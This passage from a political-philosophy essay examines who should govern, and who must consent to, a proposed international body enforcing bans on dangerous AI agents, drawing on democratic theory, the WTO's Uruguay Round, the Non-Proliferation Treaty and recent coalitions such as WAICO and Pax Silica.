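For a worldwide ban on building agents, the two principles seem to agree, because the ban applies to everyone and everyone has an interest in whether it works. A supporter of the narrower principle might reply that a farmer in Bolivia is subject to the ban only in the sense that she is subject to a ban on owning plutonium. On that reading, the real subjects are the companies, laboratories and researchers with the means to break the rule, so the electorate would consist mainly of the people the rule is supposed to restrain. Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016) that the narrower principle covers many more people than its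 supporters tend to assume, because states make many laws that claim to bind people outside their borders.

The all-subjected and all-affected principles lead to different results when the tier permits an activity. Suppose the members license one of their own laboratories to run an agent. An accident could kill outsiders, but under the all-subjected principle they have no say, because the licence doesn't require them to do anything. The all-affected principle suits an enforcer tier better because it includes them. It also covers people not yet born, who would need somebody to represent them.

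The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it faces an objection from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to a woman, and her choice will deeply affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. A member of the tier could similarly say that research on its own territory is its own business. However, the suitors had no right to marry her, whereas people arguably do have a right not to be put at serious risk of death without any say. This reply works for dangerous agents, but it is much weaker for a member's accounting software that puts foreign accountants out of work.

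In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Nearly everyone has a similar stake in avoiding a catastrophe, so nearly everyone would get a similar say over safety limits. Stakes in chip exports vary much more, so people in Taiwan and South Korea would get a larger say over those. A tier that followed this proposal would need different electorates for different decisions.

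### Who votes on the voters

The founders cannot use a vote to decide who the electorate is, because they would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Frederick Whelan set out this difficulty in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983). If nine governments vote on whether Brazil may join them, Brazil can ask who gave the nine their votes. If an earlier vote did, the same question applies to the people who voted in it.

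Who is affected by a decision can depend on what the voters decide. This is a problem for the all-affected principle, which seems attractive because it picks the voters without a vote. Suppose the members are deciding whether to license an agent that would run the world's container shipping. Dock workers in Bangladesh may lose their jobs if the members grant the licence but will carry on as before if they refuse it, so nobody can tell before the vote whether the workers should take part.

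Goodin's answer was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Because the agenda is also a choice, he concluded that practically everyone in the world should have a vote on practically everything. Many readers have seen this conclusion as a reason to drop the principle. It is less strange for an enforcer tier, whose failure could affect everyone, but giving everyone a vote would be no easier.

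In practice, the founders have to write the first list of members without a mandate from the people it leaves out. They can arrange for a wider body to revise the list later and to add members even if the founders object. But the founders may no longer want the revision when it is due, which is also a risk with Forethought's deadline for replacing its treaty.

### Power without an answer to it

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to object even to a tier that treats everyone well. It defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave can act only with the master's permission, and has good reason to flatter him and watch his moods.

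A tier could treat people well and still be their master. Its members might share cures and never threaten anyone, but a finance minister in Ghana who wanted to tax foreign AI services would have to consider how they might react. Their good character would not solve this, because the minister would be free to act only as long as it lasted.

Pettit's remedy is to let people contest decisions effectively. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he suggested that people who lose should be able to put the result down to tough luck, with no grounds to suspect a hostile will is in control. Suppose the tier refuses a training run at a laboratory in Bangalore. To pass this test, it would have to apply a published rule, give reasons and allow an appeal to judges the members could not dismiss. The laboratory would also want to know how often the members' own laboratories were refused.

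This argument does not necessarily justify more seats. The majority can still impose its will on a state with one vote among 193, whereas a reliable right of appeal gives a state some protection even if it has no vote. The difficulty is making the members obey a judge. Pettit's argument is a reason to give some of the shutdown switches in Forethought's plan to countries outside the founding group, though a hostile government could then use its switch for blackmail.

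Thomas Simpson objected to Pettit's theory in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He argued that a large enough group of anyone's fellow citizens could always combine to interfere with that person, so if the mere ability to interfere takes away freedom, nobody has ever been free. This is a serious problem for the general theory, but less so when the theory is applied to an enforcer tier, because the tier is already organised and equipped to interfere, while fellow citizens would first have to organise themselves.

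### A share of the benefits

Fairness might also require the members to share what they gain. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears her share of the risk from creating superintelligence whether or not she agrees to it, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for a risk in advance when compensation after the harm would be impossible. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

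A second argument appeals to self-interest. Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence, and an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, so most parties would do well to agree now to share the gains, much as people buy insurance. On this argument, the same holds for power, because most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none.

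Sharing wealth could also become cheap. By one calculation, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year. Members of a tier that rich would have little justification for keeping everything.

Paying people does not give them a say, however. The girl in Azerbaijan could receive $40,000 a year from a body she could neither question nor remove. In Pettit's terms, she would be a well-paid subject of a kind master. Bostrom and colleagues do not rule this out. They favour a wide distribution of power, but they also say that averting a catastrophe might require a feasible option to establish a single supreme decision-maker or intensive worldwide surveillance. Their case for sharing benefits therefore applies to any tier, whoever its members are.

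### Five ways to fill the seats

Founders who want affected people to be represented can copy several models. Most of these models give seats to governments, and some governments do not represent their people.

Regional seats are the most common compromise between a small body and a representative one. The ten elected seats on the UN Security Council are divided by region. Africa has three, Eastern Europe has one, and Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others have two each. The holder of a regional seat at best represents the neighbouring governments, which cannot give it orders. Rwanda held one of the African seats in 1994 while its government was organising the genocide of the Tutsi, and its ambassador took part in the Council's meetings about it. A regional seat in an AI enforcer tier could likewise go to the government that the region's people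 most needed protection from.

In the UN General Assembly each state has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India. Countries with about 8% of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. This arrangement represents states and protects small ones from large ones. It does little for people whose government ignores them, and nothing for the 23 million people of Taiwan, which has no seat.

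The Assembly can sometimes choose which of two rival governments to recognise. After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, the Assembly repeatedly put off a decision, which left the seat with the ambassador of the elected government. That ambassador probably had a better claim to speak for the people of Myanmar than the generals did. But he controlled nothing in the country, so he could not have let an inspector into any illegal data centre there.

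Weighting votes by population comes closer to treating people as equals. India and China would together have about 35% of the votes, although a share of votes can be a poor guide to influence. But governments would still cast the votes, and weighting would raise the Chinese government's share to about 17% even though the people it represents cannot remove it. Direct elections would avoid this problem. The European Parliament is directly elected, with 96 seats for Germany and six for Malta, which is many more than Malta's population would justify. A world parliament would need free elections in every country, or would have to leave seats empty for the countries without them.

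Seats for civil society can give people a voice that does not depend on their government. Each member state of the International Labour Organization sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against the government of the same country. Governments still nominate all four, so the rules require them to choose the non-government delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations, and the conference can reject a delegate who is not a genuine representative. During the Cold War, Western employers complained that the "employers" from communist countries were managers of state firms.

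The Global Fund, a large buyer of medicines, reserves a voting seat on its board for communities affected by the diseases it fights. The equivalent for AI is harder to identify because AI affects everyone. Such seats represent people who are already organised, and well-funded safety organisations in California and London could send somebody much more easily than a farmers' union in Malawi could.

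A lottery can reach the rest of the people affected. Before the 2021 UN climate conference, the organisers of a Global Assembly randomly selected 100 points on the world map, favouring densely populated places. Local organisations near each point recruited candidates, and a second lottery picked one person from each place so that the group roughly matched the world's population by sex, age and education. The members deliberated for weeks and issued a non-binding declaration.

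With 100 members, each one stands for about 80 million people. Germany could expect one member, and New Zealand would have about a 6% chance of getting any. The method represents humanity as a whole fairly well, but not any particular small country. It also bypasses governments, though a member from a dictatorship still has to go home afterwards. Such a member might speak more freely if the organisers kept the names secret.

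Cristina Lafont raised a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). People not drawn in the lottery have no control over those who were, and after weeks of study the assembly may no longer think as the public does. Lafont argues that asking everyone else to accept its conclusions therefore amounts to asking for blind deference. A tier that asked the excluded parties to trust its own experts would also be asking for blind deference, so the objection does not show that a lottery would be worse than the alternatives. It does suggest that such an assembly should question the tier's members in public rather than decide on the public's behalf.

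### Whether the tier has to be democratic

Fully applying the all-affected principle would give everyone in the world an equal say in how the tier operates. Buchanan and Keohane call this the Global Democracy View and reject it as a requirement for international bodies. No political structure exists through which the world's people could control such a body. If somebody built one as a federation of existing states, many of those states would be undemocratic or otherwise illegitimate, and would have no legitimacy to pass on.

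They also think that there is no global public, meaning a worldwide community that broadly agrees on which matters it should decide together and habitually discusses them. People also don't agree on the values by which to judge a common interest, or even that they need a world government of any kind. Finally, besides elections, a democracy worth having needs a free press, an active civil society and institutions that check officials, and the world is even further from having these. Demanding all this now could deprive valuable institutions of the public support they depend on.

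Buchanan and Keohane do not think the consent of democratic states is enough either. These states tend to be richer and more powerful than others, so a body that answered only to them might serve them at the expense of the world's worst-off people. This objection applies directly to a tier like Belfield's, whose members would all be democracies or companies based in them. Buchanan and Keohane's proposed remedy is the outside scrutiny built into their Complex Standard.

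Defenders of global democracy can accept most of these facts and still dispute the conclusion. In *Global Democracy: In the Beginning* (2010), Goodin pointed out that democracy within states also began before everyone could vote, when rulers had to answer to a few people about a few things, as King John did to his barons in 1215. More people were included over the following centuries. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi argued in *Is Global Democracy Possible?* (2011) that research on states has found hardly any condition that democracy strictly needs. India, for example, has kept holding elections since it was a poor country with hundreds of languages. An AI tier might need even less common ground than a state, since its voters would have to share only a concern about AI.

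The historical reply is weaker when the rulers have advanced agents. King John gave way because the barons had soldiers and he needed their money. Later rulers widened the franchise partly because they depended on taxpayers, workers and conscripts. A tier whose agents could do the work and the fighting would depend much less on outsiders, so there is little reason to expect it to become accountable to more people over time. If the founders mean to include more people eventually, they should probably write that into the agreement and bring those people in before the members have the agents.

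Forethought admits that its list of founders is unjust, but defends it on the grounds that an American project would be narrower still. This is a reason to prefer nine countries to one, but it does not explain why there should be only nine. The United States would hold a majority of the votes in any case, so it would lose little formal control if India, Brazil and Nigeria were also founders. The better argument against adding them is security, because each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and could leak it or have it stolen.

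### Who has a say in AI governance today

Most countries have had little part in the main efforts to govern AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which frameworks multiply but only a few states participate continuously in the most significant ones. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

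The UN's scientific panel on AI spreads its places much more widely. It has 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two may have the same nationality or work for the same institution, so the United States and China have two each. The experts serve in a personal capacity rather than as government delegates, which partly avoids the problem of governments that do not represent their people. But the panel only assesses evidence, and the United States still voted against it, which suggests that it would also oppose a representative body with the power to stop a training run.

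Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the entry rules of fifteen international AI bodies and agreements, scoring breadth of membership from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (open to every state). Four scored 1, two from the UN system and two led by China. The international network of AI safety institutes scored lowest, at 0.25, and the G7's code for AI developers scored 0.30.

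The study also scored each body's emphasis by adding up its attention to sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its attention to rights and safety. All four bodies that admit members by shared values leaned towards rights and safety. None of the four open to every state did, though the UN's panel and dialogue scored exactly in the middle.

If this pattern held for an enforcer tier, a representative membership might be less interested in safety than a narrow one, and might vote to loosen the ban. Fifteen hand-picked cases are weak evidence, and the codes come from the bodies' statements of purpose, so they record what founders announced, not how members vote. Countries outside the AI industry have as much to lose from a catastrophe as those in it, and less to gain from taking the risk. They may emphasise development in these bodies because they expect others to take care of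 safety, or because nobody has offered them a share of the benefits.

The breadth score measures only who may join. The UN's panel and dialogue, which rest on an Assembly of 193 states, scored 1, and so did WAICO, which had no members at the time.

### Two coalitions with opposite rules of entry

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported 38 signatories by mid-August. Some of them, such as Laos, had joined none of the seven initiatives in the UN's count.

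Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describe the proposed organisation as open to any sovereign state, whatever its values or type of government. Governments can therefore join whether or not they represent anyone. In June, Guey and colleagues credited the organisation with only one of five working parts (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership) and noted that nobody had yet specified who would pay and who would decide. The founding agreement has since specified some of this, but open membership does not determine how much influence a new member will have in an organisation that China proposed and hosts.

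The United States has selected the members of its coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in 2025 to secure the supply of AI models, chips and critical minerals among partners. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said in June 2026 that it would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group", according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Pax Silica then had 24 member countries, and 35 countries had signed a looser statement on AI. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but reports complaints that it is non-binding, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico.

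In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the statement's 35 signatories (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The draft said that a commitment to Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It did not name China, but an American official said that countries "can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send it or whether it would change first.

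The letter mattered most to Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both coalitions. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* relayed reports that Kazakhstan was being pressed to choose between them, but the State Department has not publicly confirmed sending the letter. On 22 October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still listed the country as a member of both. Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers run on American Nvidia chips, and the first was delayed by the wait for an American export licence.

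In November, Washington formed a smaller group within the coalition when ten Pax Silica countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did more than a dozen other members, so its absence does not show that Washington had enforced the draft letter. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the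 Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

The ten countries have about a quarter of the world's population, nearly three times the share of Forethought's nine founders. India accounts for more than two thirds of that quarter. Members need not be democracies, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies whose rulers do not face elections. Countries seem to qualify by being useful to the American supply chain and willing to side with Washington.

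Neither coalition is an enforcer tier, because neither forbids anyone from building agents. If either tried to enforce such a ban, one of the two leading AI powers would not be a member. WAICO's membership rule would let the United States join, whereas Pax Silica's purpose is to compete with China.

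## Membership by consent

Countries joined the American and Chinese coalitions by agreement, and Kazakhstan joined both. If Washington makes Kazakhstan choose, it will presumably agree to leave one, but that agreement will be weak evidence of what it wanted. The consent criterion requires the real agreement of those who must obey. A tier could meet this criterion without being representative if every country agreed to let the same nine governments run it. A world parliament could be representative and still lack the consent of a third of its members if it outlawed AI agents over their objections.

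How much authority an agreement gives depends on who agrees, what they agree to and what happens to them if they refuse.

### What a signature covers

International law lets almost any government, elected or not, consent on its country's behalf. A stricter standard would accept consent only from democratic governments, and the strictest would require it directly from the public.

A party may consent to a ban, to particular enforcers or to particular acts of force. Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, committing itself to have no nuclear weapons, and it accepted IAEA inspections. It never agreed to let other states bomb its nuclear facilities, as Israel and then the United States did in June 2025.

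Scher and colleagues cite those attacks as a precedent for the "Protective Actions" in their draft treaty, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party could take such action, as a last resort, on credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. A government that signed would accept this in advance and promise not to retaliate. It would also accept future changes to the rules, because the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could amend the treaty without the other parties' approval.

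The draft treaty makes it hard for a country to refuse membership or to leave. A country that does not sign may not own the AI chips that the treaty covers. A country that signs can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them permanently. It would still be subject to Protective Actions after it left. These terms make sense if a single breakout could kill everyone, but under them a country's continued membership would be weak evidence that it still accepted the enforcers.

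### Why the agreement of governments is not enough

On a traditional view, which Buchanan and Keohane call the Pedigree View, an international body is legitimate if states created it by consenting through recognised legal procedures. They first object that illegitimate governments have no legitimacy to pass on, an objection they also make to a global federation of existing states. If a military junta signs a treaty restricting what its people may build, its signature does not make the treaty any more legitimate for those people. Asking states to reaffirm their consent every few years would identify governments that had changed their minds, but it would not solve this problem.

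If the consent of such governments cannot make a body legitimate, it is hard to see why a body should need it. A defender might say that requiring consent stops strong states from exploiting weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this protection is not worth giving every tyranny a veto. They add that weak states are a majority in multilateral bodies, and generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those bodies than from powerful states dominating them.

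The point about vetoes applies fully to AI, since a ban that needed North Korea's agreement might never start. The point about numbers is less reassuring, because weak states can use their majority only in a body they belong to, and an enforcer tier would leave most of them out.

Consent from democracies has more weight, because imposing rules on a democratic people without its agreement seems to violate its right to govern itself. Buchanan and Keohane think this right has limits, and a majority that persecutes a minority cannot invoke it in its defense. Not every democracy has to agree, either. Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002, and a body set up to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected. They therefore adopt a strong presumption that a body is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens'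 rights.

An AI tier could probably survive the objection of a democracy whose own company was running the most dangerous project. But if Brazil, South Africa and most other democracies outside the tier also objected, the presumption would count heavily against it.

Even the consent of every democracy would not be enough. It would leave out people living elsewhere, and it would give voters only a remote influence over what the enforcers did. For example, a Danish voter helps elect a parliament, which supports a government, which signs a treaty. The treaty's council appoints a director, whose staff reject a training run in Copenhagen. Buchanan and Keohane argue that somewhere along such a chain the popular will has so little effect that democratic control is nominal. This is already a problem inside states, and an international body makes the chain longer.

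### Consent that a country cannot afford to refuse

Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that weak democracies consent freely. A country needs to belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) to take full part in the world economy, so joining is hardly voluntary. They cite Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002), a study of how countries reached agreement in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

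The WTO came out of the Uruguay Round, trade negotiations that ran from 1986 to 1994. GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, worked by consensus, so any country could formally block a decision. *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (Christiano 2015) describes how the United States and the European Community got around this. They wanted new agreements on intellectual property and services, which most developing countries had long opposed. They planned to leave the 1947 agreement and refound it in 1994 as part of a package that countries had to accept whole. A developing country that refused would have lost the trade concessions of the previous forty years. The United States and the European Community produced about half of the world's output at the time, and the developing countries signed.

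In a passage that Christiano quotes, Steinberg reports that the United States received deeper concessions than it gave, while India, South Korea and Thailand gave much deeper ones than they received. Several economic models predicted that some developing countries would have lower national income, at least in the short run. Steinberg finds more broadly that governments have bargained within the rules to launch trade rounds but used power from outside the rules to close them. Steinberg calls the consensus procedure "organized hypocrisy" and says powerful states kept it partly because it helped them learn what other states wanted when they were setting the agenda.

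The developing countries did better by signing than by refusing, and the United States was legally free to leave an old treaty, so this could be called a hard bargain. Whether it was also coercion depends partly on what the weaker side had a right to. Robert Nozick argued in *Coercion* (1969) that a threat makes someone worse off than they would normally and properly expect to be, while an offer makes them better off. If the members of a tier decline to share their newest model with Peru, they withhold something it never had, but if they threaten to disable a Peruvian data centre whose owners bought the chips legally and use them harmlessly, they threaten something Peru can reasonably expect to keep.

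A rough test of whether a country joins voluntarily is whether it would still sign if refusing left it no worse off than before the tier existed. Most countries might sign the ban itself on those terms. Peru, for example, has no superintelligence programme to give up, and it would be safer if nobody else had one. Agreeing that the United States and China should enforce the ban is a much larger concession, and the founders would be more likely to need threats to get it.

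### A defence of state consent

Christiano accepts much of this criticism but still wants to build on state consent. He thinks states are by far the most important way to make large-scale power answerable to ordinary people, and that international campaign groups can only play a supporting role. He also thinks majority voting would be worse, because one vote per state ignores population and one vote per person would let China outvote Vietnam on any treaty between them. Either method could impose laws that don't fit a country's legal and political system, whereas a government that negotiates a treaty can work out how to make it fit.

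His version requires that the consenting states be highly representative of their people, that there be room for experts, and that the negotiation treat the parties as equals. Ideally, each society's bargaining power would depend on how much it has at stake. Christiano points out that voluntary bargaining tends instead to favor whoever needs the agreement least, because that party can hold out longest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trade is a much smaller share of the economy in the United States than in many other countries, so the United States can more easily walk away from a trade deal. By the same logic, a country with no AI industry would be in a weak position. It would face the danger of a race without the prospect of winning it, so it might accept almost any terms that ended the race.

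Christiano also limits the right to refuse. The world has some aims that every state is morally required to help with, such as preserving international security and avoiding environmental catastrophe. A state may decline a treaty that serves one of these aims only if it gives an adequate explanation. The explanation may be mistaken, but it must not be any of the following:

- irrational, which means going against the vast majority of scientific opinion;
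- unscrupulous, as when a state leaves the work to others and enjoys the result;
- self-defeating, as when a state insists on its own preferred scheme and so wrecks one that would have served everybody's aims.

A crushing or severely unfair burden is also an acceptable reason. If a state has no adequate explanation, the others may pressure it and in some cases coerce it.

Preventing an AI catastrophe would fit easily among these aims, although Christiano does not list it. But his test would permit less pressure than supporters of a ban might hope. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Because opinion is this divided, a government that thought the risk small would not be defying the vast majority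 of scientists. But a government that stayed out so that it could build superintelligence while the others stopped would clearly be unscrupulous.

The hardest case is a government that accepts the ban but not the United States and China as its enforcers. If it proposes other enforcers who could do the job, it seems to have an adequate explanation for refusing. On Christiano's view, the founders could then press other countries to stop building dangerous AI, but would have much less licence to press them to accept the founders' own authority.

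One of his reasons for letting states stay out is weaker for AI than for trade or poverty. Nobody knows how to solve these problems, he argues, so different groups of states should be free to try different solutions. A failed experiment in trade or poverty policy might mean a few years of slow growth, but one group's failure with AI could kill people in all the others.

Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, also questions the structure of the theory, describing it as adding up consent twice, first from individuals and then from states. He argues that it does not fully account for the constraints that international legitimacy places on democracies themselves. Christiano (2016) replied to his critics that it is not obvious why voluntary agreement among a small number of groups, suitably qualified, could not produce egalitarian decisions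 for the common good. Perhaps it could, but he says he does not yet know how to turn his principles into rules for negotiation, and the Uruguay Round fell far short of them.

### Choosing one's own enforcers

Under the precommitment regime that Buchanan and Keohane prefer to a coalition of democracies, a country consents early, while it can still refuse. Its elected government signs a contract with a group of other democracies, the guarantors, allowing them to intervene later on its territory. Buchanan and Keohane treat the country's people as the real party to the contract and the government as their agent. This is meant to answer lawyers who say that a state cannot consent to the use of force against itself, since the guarantors would fight only a regime that had pushed the people aside.

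The contract states who may intervene and when. The basic trigger is a humanitarian disaster with massive human rights violations, after the elected government has lost control and the Security Council has failed to act. A country can add other triggers, such as a military coup, but every trigger must involve violence or the threat of it. Buchanan and Keohane rule out "creeping authoritarianism" by an elected government because the criteria for recognising it are too unclear.

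A legitimate government can cancel the contract at any time, but people who have seized power by force cannot. The Security Council might void the contract by a procedural vote, which no member can veto, if the protected government stopped holding fair elections or jailed its opponents. The contract also lapses if that government threatens its neighbours. The guarantors have to help the country strengthen its own ability to keep order, which makes an intervention less likely.

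A new democracy that does not control its own army might sign to deter a coup. Another country might expect someone to intervene eventually and sign so that it can at least choose who does. The second motive applies well to AI.

Suppose Kenya accepts a ban on dangerous agents and signs contracts with Japan, Brazil and South Africa as guarantors, which may inspect its data centres and, if necessary, disconnect them. The triggers could be an undeclared chip cluster above the size limit, a model its operators could no longer control, or an armed group taking over a data centre. Kenya could replace a guarantor that abused its access, and an assembly of excluded states could void contracts that had become a cover for forbidden projects. Kenyan officials would probably cooperate more willingly with these inspectors than with Americans who might report to a competitor.

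Membership by consent has partial precedents. Since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency that works alongside the IAEA. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires both the suspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors, but it gives the suspected country no say in who may use force.

The most obvious weakness is that a country could name lax or friendly guarantors. The founders could require it to choose from an approved list, but then whoever approved the list would have much of the power. The guarantors might also break their promise. Buchanan and Keohane hope that clear triggers and the damage to a guarantor's reputation would discourage this. Hardware might help more. Scher and colleagues mention chips with locks that need continuing approval from several parties. If the guarantors controlled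 those approvals, they could shut down a data centre by declining to renew them, without sending anyone there.

Cancellation is harder to deal with. Buchanan and Keohane can let a country leave at will because their contract exists mainly to protect that country's own people. An AI contract would also protect everyone else, and a government could cancel the day before starting a forbidden training run. A long notice period would prevent this, but during that period the guarantors would be acting on consent that the country had withdrawn.

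Precommitment cannot replace an enforcer tier, mainly because some countries would never sign. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme works even if only five countries join, because those five are safer and nobody else is worse off, but a ban on dangerous agents could fail because of one country outside it. Their scheme is also open only to democracies, so it would exclude China and the Gulf monarchies with large AI projects.

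Enforcement against a country that never signed therefore needs a justification other than consent. Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", so using it against a training run stretches the law considerably. The moral argument is better, since people do not need an attacker's permission to defend themselves, and a project that might kill everyone is a threat even if its owners mean well.

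Self-defence justifies stopping only projects that are actually dangerous. It does not obviously justify a limit with a wide safety margin, or taking chips from a country that uses them to read medical scans. Members of a tier would then have broader powers over countries that had signed than over those that had not. This would give countries a reason not to sign, unless signing brought benefits that made up for the extra restrictions.

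### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the largest example of states agreeing to an unequal status in return for benefits. It has 191 parties, and all but the five recognised nuclear powers have promised not to have nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Each country also gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build a bomb, and this probably mattered more to many governments than either article.

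The original treaty had a useful protection for the parties without weapons. The treaty's first term ran for 25 years from 1970, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. With fixed periods, the parties without weapons could have asked for progress on disarmament as a condition of each renewal.

In May 1995 they gave up that leverage. The United States and its allies had campaigned hard for an indefinite extension, more than a hundred states supported it, and the conference approved it without a vote. The parties without weapons received a set of principles on disarmament, a stronger review process and a resolution supporting a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The principles called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996. China tested a weapon four days after the decision, and a month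 later France announced that it would resume testing. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created.

The nuclear powers can point to a fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, mainly because of cuts by Washington and Moscow. They also note that Article VI requires negotiation and sets no deadline. But all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the promise, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

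In July 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. It came into force in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. Most supporters see the new treaty as a way of carrying out Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they have stayed in that treaty. They still accept its ban on getting nuclear weapons, but they no longer accept, if they ever did, that five states may keep them indefinitely.

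Nearly universal consent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not removed the need to deal with countries that refuse. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the Security Council still imposed sanctions after it tested a weapon in 2006. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could make a similar commitment on AI.

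The obvious lesson for the founders of an AI tier is to keep the expiry date, so that the members' privileges lapse unless the excluded parties renew them. The members would then have to keep their promises to get another term. This works only while the excluded parties have leverage. In 1970, Sweden, West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, so the nuclear powers had good reason to offer them something. After a decade without advanced AI, the excluded parties might have no comparable threat to make. The terms would therefore have to be short, perhaps two or three years, and the first renewal would need to come before the members had agents that could do without everyone else.

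### Terms for countries outside the project

Forethought tries to make its AGI project attractive even to countries that do not join. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not exceeded the project's training limit without permission and has not attacked members, by cyber attack or otherwise. Such a country would have restricted access to the project's models, be able to trade in AI products, have its sovereignty respected, and receive some of the profits and a fair share of "newly-valuable resources".

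The equity is more definite than anything the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers. Forethought would reserve 10% of the project for countries in good standing, divided half equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, Kenya would own about 0.06%. That share could be worth a great deal of money if the project came to dominate the world economy, but it would bring hardly any influence, since only countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on the board.

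Countries that are not in good standing get none of these benefits, and the members cut them out of all AI-related trade. Under the draft treaty, a country cannot appeal the members' decision about its standing. The trade penalty would grow over time. If AI designed most medicines, machines and software, "AI-related trade" might cover most of what a country needed to buy. A government deciding whether to accept the rule would then be in much the same position as a developing country at the end of the Uruguay Round.

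The promise to respect sovereignty is the most troubling part, because a country that loses its good standing also loses the promise. The UN Charter already prohibits states from using force against each other's territorial integrity or political independence. The members would be offering Kenya something it was entitled to anyway, and implying that they might use AI against it if it refused, which in Nozick's terms would be a threat. Forethought could fix this fairly easily by making the promise to every country, with an exception for stopping a specific dangerous project. Equity, profits and access to models could remain as rewards.

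The trade penalty is harder to give up because, as Forethought explains, its purpose is to make countries follow minimal safety standards. A milder version could cover only advanced chips and the project's own models, leaving out medicines and other ordinary goods that AI had helped to design. Some governments might then choose to accept the penalty rather than follow the standards. A harsher penalty would probably increase compliance, but each country's agreement would be weaker evidence that it accepted the members' authority.

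### What "strong public buy-in" would mean

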